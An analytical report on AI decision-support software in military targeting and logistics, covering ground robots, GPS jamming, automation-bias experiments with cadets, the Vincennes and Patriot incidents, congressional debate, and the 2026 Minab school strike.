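Planners can end up with a worse plan if they start with the most important target. Suppose one aircraft can carry either a bunker-piercing bomb or an ordinary one, and a second can carry only ordinary bombs. The commander values a radar at 12 and a bunker at 10. Sending the first aircraft to the radar leaves no aircraft able to attack the bunker, so the plan is worth 12. Sending it to the bunker and the second aircraft to the radar is worth 22. A real plan involves such choices for hundreds of targets at once.

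Software would help more with some stages of the 72-hour cycle than with others. The table follows Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's assessment.

| Stage | What software could do |
|---|---|
| Settling objectives | Outside the study, because it is mainly strategic planning |
| Developing and ranking targets | Save time by replacing separate spreadsheets and slides with shared data |
| Choosing weapons | Gather the information, while experienced planners still choose |
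| Allocating aircraft | Produce a schedule in minutes |
| Writing the air tasking order | Fill in call signs, frequencies and refuelling details almost automatically |

Software could most clearly save time on allocation, which now takes about 12 to 18 hours, judging by a 2005 Air Force dissertation. With software, it might take a few hours, including human review. If it took three, the saving would be 9 to 15 hours, but most of the cycle would remain unless the other stages also became faster.

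A missing fact can also produce a schedule that is impossible to fly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a target that needs four long-range missiles. The software finds two aircraft that can carry two each and two pilots who are free. But if the pilots' qualifications are recorded only in the squadron's own files, the software can't check whether either pilot is currently qualified to fire the missile, so someone still has to call the squadron.

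### Robots and cargo drones

Armies can also reduce the danger of a supply route by taking people off it, and Ukraine has gone furthest with this. Large lorries bring supplies to distribution points behind the front. Soldiers then take them forward in pickups, then in smaller vehicles, and finally on foot. Bidochko (2026) explains in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that each transfer reduces the load and creates patterns that Russian reconnaissance can detect. Robots now cover much of the final stretch, and heavy drones fly almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions.

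Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 30,000 supply and evacuation missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Mission counts don't show how much cargo arrived, so tonnage is a better measure. Bidochko reports that robots delivered 30 tons a month for Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade in January 2025 and 300 a year later. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90% of deliveries.

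Many machines were lost in making these gains. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him never made it back, and the seventh brought him out alive after a 64-kilometre mission. Six failed trips by human rescuers could have killed many people.

Armies that lose ground robots may also have to send people on supply runs again. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that Russia now has to use troops and armoured vehicles to move supplies. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally is only 3,213 since 2022. The two figures can't both be complete counts of the same thing, and Ukraine has an interest in reporting Russian difficulties.

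A person steers most of these machines remotely, using a camera and a radio link. Robots that find their own way are much newer. A regiment of Ukraine's Khartiia corps completed its first autonomous supply mission in October 2026, travelling 19 kilometres in the Kharkiv sector, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's New Battlefield Robot Drove, Swam and Hauled Ammo for 40 Km* reports that an amphibious robot carried supplies and ammunition 40 kilometres over land and water on its first frontline mission. A commander can't work out from single successful trips how often later ones will fail.

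American trials are at an earlier stage. Nieberg (2026) reports in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* that five companies are competing in an Army programme that offers up to $30 million in prizes for self-driving vehicles on bases. At Fort Benning, people spend the first weeks driving the vehicles along approved routes to map the roads. This method suits bases, where roads seldom change, better than front lines, where new craters may appear daily. The Army also plans to test supply-hauling robots in the cold at Camp Ripley, Minnesota, according to *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026).

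The US Marine Corps' TRV-150 cargo drone can carry about 68 kilograms over roughly 14 kilometres, so moving one ton takes 15 flights. Drones of this size suit batteries, blood and small-arms ammunition better than artillery shells, which typically weigh more than 40 kilograms each.

### Jamming, false positions and lost contact

Vehicles and planning software both rely heavily on satellite navigation. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and arrive extremely faint, so a small transmitter nearby can drown them in noise. This jamming usually leaves the receiver unable to calculate its position.

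Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver often gives no warning. The enemy transmits imitation satellite signals, and the receiver calculates a false position from them. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny timing error can put the calculated position on the wrong street. A human driver may notice that a bridge on the map isn't there, but a self-driving vehicle that relies on its receiver may leave a cleared lane and enter a minefield.

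Engineers also give vehicles ways to navigate without satellites. Wheel sensors and instruments that measure acceleration and turning can track a vehicle's movement, but their errors build up. An error of 1% of the distance travelled would put a robot 190 metres off after 19 kilometres. Cameras can correct this by matching the surroundings to a stored map. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that early Tomahawk missiles navigated by comparing the ground below with terrain maps before GPS was available. Comparing several methods can also expose a false signal. If the satellite position jumps 300 metres in a second while the wheel sensors measure only five metres of travel, the satellite position is wrong. A spoofer who shifts the position slowly is harder to catch.

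Jamming can also cut the link between a vehicle and its operator, so someone has to decide in advance what the vehicle will do when it loses contact.

| Response | When it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | The signal returns within a few minutes | A stationary vehicle on a watched road is an easy target |
| Go back the way it came | The outward route was quiet | The enemy can follow it to the unit that launched it |
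| Continue to the destination | The vehicle can steer itself and the load is urgent | Nobody can warn it about a new danger ahead |
| Fly home or land, for a drone | The drone knows where it is | A false position can lead it to the wrong place |

The best response to losing contact with a robot depends on its load and the road. Bidochko describes a robot sent to fetch a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk in March 2026, along a route that commanders considered too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. Stopping briefly with a casualty aboard may be acceptable if the alternative is driving through mines without contact. If the robot is carrying water, an operator might prefer it to keep going.

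Interference can mislead headquarters as well. If a jammed convoy disappears from the map, planning software may count it as lost and send another. If the map keeps showing the convoy's last known position, the software may treat that road as blocked even though the convoy left it an hour ago. The map should mark a convoy that has stopped reporting as silent and show the time of its last report.

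### What the commander has to decide

It makes sense to let convoy leaders stop or turn back without permission, because they can see problems such as a collapsed bridge. They should need headquarters' approval to join another road, since headquarters knows whether other convoys will soon reach the next crossing. Headquarters should also record every change, so that it can spot roads that leaders keep refusing even though the software rates them as safe. The risk figures for those roads are probably wrong.

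Changing a convoy's route takes longer once it has left, because it has to turn back. Staff may still be tempted to change routes with every new report, since software can replan in minutes. In the earlier example, B stops being better than A when its risk passes 2%. Suppose the convoy is already 20 minutes along B, with all the danger still ahead. Finishing the trip takes another 2 hours 40 minutes, while turning back and taking A takes 2 hours 20 minutes and carries A's 4% risk. Turning back is worthwhile only if B's risk exceeds about 3.3%. A report that puts B's risk at 2.5% would therefore justify switching to A before departure, but not at this point.

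When there isn't enough ammunition, the software's objective determines which units go short. Suppose two batteries need 400 shells each and only 600 are available. If the software minimises travel costs and treats all shells as equally valuable, it will tend to give the nearer battery all 400 and the farther one only 200. That would be a serious mistake if the farther battery is supporting tomorrow's main attack. As with the threshold for flagging targets, commanders need to set these priorities themselves before the software runs. Barron notes that if staff spot a shortage 24 to 48 hours ahead, they usually have time to move stock between units or ask a higher headquarters for help.

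The hardest choice is when to take people off a dangerous road and accept slower deliveries. The robot near Pokrovsk needed 12 hours to travel about 12 kilometres each way. Suppose that 400 of the 500 lost with a convoy represents the crew, with the same difficulty of putting a number on lives as in targeting, and that robots could deliver the same load along A in six hours instead of two. If lorries and robots face the same risk p, the costs are:

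- lorries: 20 + 500p
- robots: 60 + 100p

Lorries and robots cost the same at a risk of 10%. At 7.5%, close to the earlier loss rate near Kupiansk, the lorries cost 57.5 and the robots 67.5. At 30%, close to the recent rate, the lorries cost 170 and the robots 90. A commander relying on the old rate would keep sending lorry crews long after robots had become the lower-cost choice.

But a battery with three hours of shells left can't wait six hours for the next delivery. The commander has to send the robots before the shortage becomes urgent, or choose between risking a crew and letting the guns run out of shells.

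## What human review catches under time pressure

Before signing a convoy order, a commander may phone the battery, ask when someone last checked the road and think about the crew, or may just see that the software recommends road B and sign. The signed order looks the same either way. Strikes raise the same problem. Officials' main assurance about military AI is that a person approves every attack, but the value of that assurance depends on what the person does before approving.

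### Approval and judgment

A recommendation is formally approved once someone with the authority to approve it does so. Informed judgment also requires that this person considered whether the recommendation was right and would have refused it if the evidence had been against it.

To exercise judgment, a reviewer needs time to examine the evidence and have second thoughts. They also need independent information, because a reviewer who sees only the software's label and score can do little except agree. The reviewer has to be competent in the subject and know how the software tends to fail. Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse. A captain who must justify every refusal to an impatient general, but never an approval, has very little of that authority in practice.

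In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) explain why a person whom the designers put "in the loop" may still be unable to intervene. The person may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step, or may be too slow, as any human would be in high-frequency trading. Automation bias can also hinder intervention. Wood and Rebera add that judgment is a finite resource, so a reviewer may have less of it for the day's 200th nomination than for the first, even with the same time for each.

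They also describe a case where review works. Software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a security officer checks the video and sees that the man isn't carrying a weapon. The officer would probably have missed the mistake if the screen had shown only the word "threat".

An approval is informative only if the reviewer would have rejected a bad nomination. Suppose 2% of nominations are wrong. A careless reviewer approves 99% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones, so 1.9% of the approved nominations are wrong, almost the same as before. A careful reviewer approves 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, which lowers that share to 0.6%.

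The approval rate alone doesn't distinguish the careful reviewer from the careless one. The careless reviewer approves about 99% of nominations and the careful one about 94%, while a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. A headquarters that approves nearly every nomination may therefore have excellent software or very poor review. To find out which, someone has to know how many wrong nominations went in, and a seeded-error test provides that number.

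### The aircraft-identification experiments

People can trust a machine's advice too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a reviewer may not look for a clinic because the no-strike search found nothing. Algorithm aversion leads people to reject correct advice, which can be just as deadly. A commander who dismisses a correct warning about a launcher may lose soldiers to that launcher.

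Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both tendencies in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice and could change their answers. They changed them more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect of knowledge levelled off among those who knew most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

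Soldiers might behave differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds, five easy and five hard, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In each test round, the participant gave an answer and usually then saw a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the conditions or as still undergoing testing, and they decided at random whether its advice was right. After seeing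 the advice, the participant could keep the original answer or switch. In rounds without advice, the first answer stood.

The main results cover only easy rounds with AI advice, because in hard rounds an obscured feature could make the answer impossible to verify.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% (143) | 3.9% (20) |
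| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most useful for judging review. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in twelve and civilians nearly one time in five. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The cadets' true rate could plausibly be from 4.4% to 12.1%.

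Kahn and colleagues label the fourth row "algorithm aversion" and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. About half of the advice should have been right, which implies that the cadets kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten rounds with right advice. But cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so many had presumably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer, so the study provides much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

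The civilians' practice score also complicates the comparison. They scored 52% with no time limit, and guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so some of the measured automation bias may have been sensible. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

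Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped the cadets resist the AI's wrong advice, but say they can't prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the AI part of this explanation, because once they accounted for the difference between cadets and civilians, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice. West Point may teach something else that helps, such as sticking to a decision under pressure, or it may attract people who already do this.

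Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst. Cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, and the civilians' figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. A headquarters that replaced its software with a confident human adviser might therefore have much the same problem. (The study's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact percentages.)

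Cadets responded much more to claims about testing. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. In the experiment, these descriptions had no connection with whether the advice was right. The study treats the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life, but here cadets who gave the descriptions weight were relying on a reassuring label. A commander could make the same mistake with software that its developers had tested thoroughly, but in a different country.

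The study has other limits. The participants were students aged about 22, not officers with years of experience in targeting. Only 45% of the 529 cadets the course director emailed completed the survey, which earned them a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The survey took about 12 minutes, so it couldn't measure how people perform in the tenth hour of a shift, and the cadets' mistakes put no lives at risk. The civilians answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission.

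The biggest difference from a real headquarters is that the cadets committed to an answer before seeing any advice. A targeting officer often sees the software's yellow box first and has no earlier opinion to defend. The cadets also had a guide showing exactly what to look for, whereas an officer looking at the roof of a building can't see who is inside. The officer's task is more like the hard rounds that the main analysis left out. The 8.3% rate is therefore probably closer to a best case than to a forecast of how many errors get past review in war.

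### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Human error and software error have both led to air defence disasters in combat. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading correct data from the ship's Aegis system. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft after the Patriot software misclassified them.

According to the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Aegis supplied correct readings, but the crew had to use them to identify the aircraft. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a code of the kind civilian aircraft use. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and associated it with a code used by Iranian fighters. Kahn and colleagues give a simpler account, in which Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this output.

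The Vincennes is an imperfect example of algorithm aversion. The inquiry concluded that stress and fixation on the task may have led crew members to distort the data without realising it. It didn't find that they had seen a correct answer and decided the computer was wrong. They were already in a gun battle with Iranian boats and expected an attack from the air. More faith in computers wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the crew believed the computer showed a descending aircraft, and someone needed to read the altitude again to correct that.

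In March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, writes in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that the Patriot crews trusted automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them.

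The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado focuses more on what the crew lacked. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was coming for them. They had about a minute to decide. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so it had less information about friendly aircraft in the wider area. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

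A general rule to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would therefore have been bad advice for one of the two crews. Both crews had a wrong identification that further readings could have corrected. Waiting could have been fatal if a real missile had been heading for the Patriot battery, but a commander approving a strike on a building can seldom give that reason for acting on the first reading.

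### Why better software can make errors harder to catch

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, so the software and its reviewers are not necessarily independent filters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. If the software is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of errors, 0.6% of nominations will be both wrong and approved, but that share will be higher if the reviewers' catch rate falls.

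One likely explanation is that a reviewer who finds a mistake every few days, rather than every ten minutes, has less reason to keep looking and gets used to approving. Just Security adds that people can lose skills they no longer practise, so a reviewer may be less able to recognise an error when one appears.

Improving the software also makes a reviewer's doubts less likely to be justified. Suppose a reviewer questions 70% of wrong nominations and 5% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 nominations.

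| Share of nominations that are wrong | Wrong ones questioned | Right ones questioned | Share of doubts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 40 | 78% |
| 2% | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| 0.2% | About 1 | 50 | 3% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. Colleagues soon learn to take objections seriously with the worst software, but with the best they find that 97% of objections are unfounded, and the reviewer may well start keeping quiet. A headquarters that judges reviewers by how often their objections prove correct will encourage this silence, even though the occasional justified objection may save a family.

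The errors also change. Obvious ones, such as a model mistaking buses for missile launchers, are the easiest for engineers to fix, so those that remain tend to look right. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. If software correctly outlines a former barracks that is now a clinic, a reviewer who checks the outline against the image will find that they match.

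More accurate software can be worth adopting even if reviewers grow complacent and catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an old system is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 targets and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, so 30 get through. A new system is wrong about 20, and reviewers catch only 30%, so 14 get through, less than half as many. But reviewers now remove 6 errors instead of 70, so the headquarters depends much more heavily on the software being right. A commander who still assumes the old catch rate will expect 6 errors to get through instead of 14.

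The danger is greatest when conditions change suddenly. If the enemy starts using decoys and the new system's errors rise to 100 again, reviewers who still catch only 30% will let 70 through, more than twice as many as with the old system.

### When the screen shows one option

A reviewer can only compare the options on the screen. Talbert imagines a targeting display full of buildings and heat signatures while aircraft run short of fuel. The software highlights one building, and the commander stops choosing among possible targets and only decides whether to approve that one.

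He calls this the triage trap and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already removed the others. Training commanders to be more sceptical helps with automation bias, but even a sceptical commander can't consider a target the software doesn't show.

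Suppose an enemy headquarters could be in any of three buildings, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. A commander who sees all three will notice that even the most likely building is probably the wrong one, and may keep a drone overhead for another hour. If the software shows only the first, boxed and labelled "headquarters", it looks like an established fact. The software has ranked the buildings correctly, but hiding the other two has removed the best reason to wait. A screen that shows only ways to strike also leaves out the option of doing nothing for now.

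Talbert illustrates the danger with a training exercise in which he helped play the enemy. His team's AI was monitoring hotel cameras for a member of the opposing side, who put on a simple disguise, lowered his head and left by a side door. The software found better matches on other cameras and ranked the footage of him lower. After data from another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The analyst could do this only because the footage was still available and there was time to watch it.

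Talbert's article is an argument, and one exercise doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The aircraft experiments can't test it either, because both possible answers were always on the screen. Another fair objection is that human staffs have always filtered options for commanders, who couldn't function if they had to consider every building in a city. A staff officer may leave out an alternative from habit or to please the commander. But the commander can ask that officer what else the staff considered, and may get an honest answer. With software, the commander can see the rejected options only if the designers made the system keep them and provided a way to view them.

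More options aren't always better. Three ways to bomb the same building don't help a commander who should be asking whether it is the right building. Talbert accepts that there may be no time for alternatives in missile defence. He is more concerned with planned and strategic strikes, where a mistake is most serious and commanders can often wait.

He also thinks organisations cause much of the problem. One of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre, he writes, is "The AI already checked that." An officer who hears it may assume that someone has verified the target, when the software has only compared it with its own data. Screen layout can also discourage checking, because tired people will approve more recommendations if approving takes one click and questioning takes five.

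The main problem with Israel's Lavender system may have been the standards that commanders set rather than hurried review. Kahn and colleagues attribute the system's results to those standards, and they think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

### The September 2026 hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) on 16 September 2026. In its notice, the commission specifically named decision support systems and warned of "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

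The five witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Klasing's and Brown's organisations had already taken public positions. A joint statement published by Amnesty International USA argues that a "human in the loop" cannot currently prevent the devastating consequences of AI-accelerated targeting. It adds that proposals to rely on one help normalise AI in military decisions, so a weak safeguard may do harm by making the whole system look acceptable.

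Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, argues more narrowly that decision support can weaken the judgment of the people using it, and that armed forces that deliberately shorten decision time can't then use the lack of time as an excuse. The second point distinguishes the Patriot crew, who had a minute because they thought a missile was coming, from a staff given only a minute because its commander wants a longer target list.

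The most prominent defences of the present arrangements came from outside the hearing. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump has given an assurance that a human always makes lethal decisions, and that Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, believes the existing safeguards are effective. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. He pointed out that the US military has long used automation in targeting.

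Deptula's distinction is useful, but which kind a force has depends on how carefully its reviewers work, which an organisation chart can't show. The critics identify several ways in which review can fail, but they haven't shown how often it does in a US headquarters. Kahn and colleagues describe their cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and its results are moderately encouraging. The Pentagon could settle much of this argument by measuring how many known errors its reviewers catch and publishing the result.

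Congress has also considered requiring more than human approval. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) criticises as undefined. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House draft of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for software that recommends targets or weapons.

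A separate bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs goes further. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The "or" suggests that approval alone would suffice, and a hurried click could count as approval. But for the first five years, the bill would also require a commander or operator to verify each target against a secondary source, according to the text in the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026).

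That second requirement would give reviewers some of the independent information they need, unless the secondary source was the same database the software took its description of the target from.

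## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the south-eastern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. An American analyst had noticed by 2019 that the building had become a school, but recorded this in a tool that had no link to the target database. The information never reached the commanders who approved the strike.

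The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public account depends on satellite images, people in Minab and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### From naval base to school

The building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. It became a school more than a decade ago, after it was fenced off from the rest of the base, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from local families.

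The table combines a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), with Bloomberg's findings as summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

| Date | Change at the site |
|---|---|
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | Separate entrances appear |
| 2017 | Dividing walls are complete and a play area is visible on Google Earth |
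| 2018 | An image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | A US analyst records the changes |
| 2022 | More walls separate a clinic from the buildings around it |

The analyst's note was unlikely to correct the target record. At least two US intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

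The lost note can't be the whole explanation, because staff reviewed the building several times and nobody updated its entry. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that is right, the images dated from about 2019, by which time the entrances, the play area and the painted walls were there. Even the old images should have shown a school to anyone who looked at the building afresh. The reviewers may have checked that the building was still standing without asking whether the Guard still used it.

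The no-strike list didn't prevent the strike either. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date. A US official said the people who prepared targets did not know the building was a school.

### Supplying targets for the first day

The base was probably a deliberate target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the base would have been on a target list that the US had compiled over decades, Central Command maintained and military lawyers scrutinised. Planners have years to find mistakes in such a list, but its entries can also go out of date in that time.

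In the last days of February, staff received an order for an extensive assault and had to prepare many of these targets at once. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had received messages about the age of the intelligence, which "needed to be re-vetted". According to Common Dreams, which summarised CNN's report of 7 July, the targets went onto the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the lists.

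These warnings were about old intelligence on potential targets in Iran. None of the reporting describes a message to commanders that this particular building was a school. That makes their decision easier to understand, since a warning attached to many entries doesn't stand out on any of them, but it doesn't justify the decision. The warnings identified which records to check, and the commanders had no basis for assuming that those records were still right.

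Two further reviews could have caught the error. People normally check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something looks odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. Albergotti found no indication of whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. Commanders can also order target vetting, which US doctrine treats as optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether this included formal vetting.

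The public record doesn't show which officer then approved the strike, what evidence was on the screen or how long the officer spent on it.

### The morning of 28 February

Bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40 a.m. on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When the news reached Minab, teachers started phoning parents and asking them to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

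The first missile hit at about 11:16, according to a teacher who was in the schoolyard with her preschool class. She said the second came less than a minute later. Airwars (2026) quotes a Red Crescent doctor who said that the principal moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too. Many parents said they had half an hour's notice or less. One father told a neighbour he had picked up his son and heard the explosions about ten minutes later.

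Most accounts describe two missiles hitting the school and its grounds, though an Iranian education ministry spokesman counted three. The Associated Press could not confirm the number, but it analyzed satellite images and found damage to at least five buildings in the compound. The school was therefore one of several aim points at what planners took to be a single base.

The death tolls also differ. The table uses Airwars' count, early figures from Michigan Public (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), and Iranian state media's toll, which CNN reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen).

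| Source of the figure | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |
| Michigan Public, March | At least 165 | "Many" |
| Iranian state media, soon after the strike | 168 | Not given separately |
| Iranian state media, as reported by CNN in July | 182 | 168 |
| Bloomberg Government, May | About 180 | Not given |

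The two lowest figures are the best supported, because both sets of investigators worked from the names of the dead. The prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, lowered the official total from 168 to 156 after investigations that included DNA tests. His list has 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Airwars identified 157 people by name and puts the upper end of its range at 168.

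CNN's figure may come from mistaking 168 for the number of children and adding 14 adults, which gives 182. That total is also close to Bloomberg Government's "about 180". The number 168 stayed in use partly for political reasons. Iran's footballers wore it on pins at the World Cup, and Iran's negotiators called themselves "Minab 168". Boys had classes on the school's ground floor, and more boys than girls died, although many reports describe it as a girls' school.

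### Who or what was to blame

President Trump said in March that Iran itself had hit the school, although footage had already shown a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that Iran doesn't have. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that Israel wasn't aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. Since then, people have mostly argued about why the strike happened.

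| Account | Main cause | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials and people familiar with the campaign, to Semafor in March | Analysts missed changes in the images and public information about the school | Not to blame, and might have caught the error |
| Three sources, to CNN in July | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old | None described |
| Officials involved in the inquiry, to Bloomberg in September | Old intelligence and images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI | Staff depended on it for work that had once taken them hours |

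These accounts agree that the record was wrong and that people had entered it, but they differ over whether those who used it should have known better. Albergotti wrote in March that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. CNN's sources contradict this, because they describe a message that the intelligence needed re-vetting, which is a reason to doubt it. If they are right, the March account explains how the error entered the database but not why nobody corrected it in the final days before the war.

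The September account adds two conditions that made a late check less likely. Cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and Erfan reports that no civilian harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike. Staff also used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes. This is consistent with the March claim that AI did not cause the original error, because software that didn't create a bad record can still make people more likely to approve it without looking closely.

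All three accounts come from people who may have their own interests to protect. An officer who skipped a check might prefer to blame the software, and people who worked on military AI the database. CNN's explanation deserves particular weight because its sources described a specific warning and a decision to bypass it, and the inquiry should be able to confirm or disprove both from its records.

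Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a "moribund" career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to fill the jobs. A shortage of experienced targeters would make each of these explanations more plausible.

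### What is known about Maven's part

People who say AI caused the strike may mean that Maven recommended the site, that staff expected it to flag the bad record, or that it let them work so fast that they stopped checking. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

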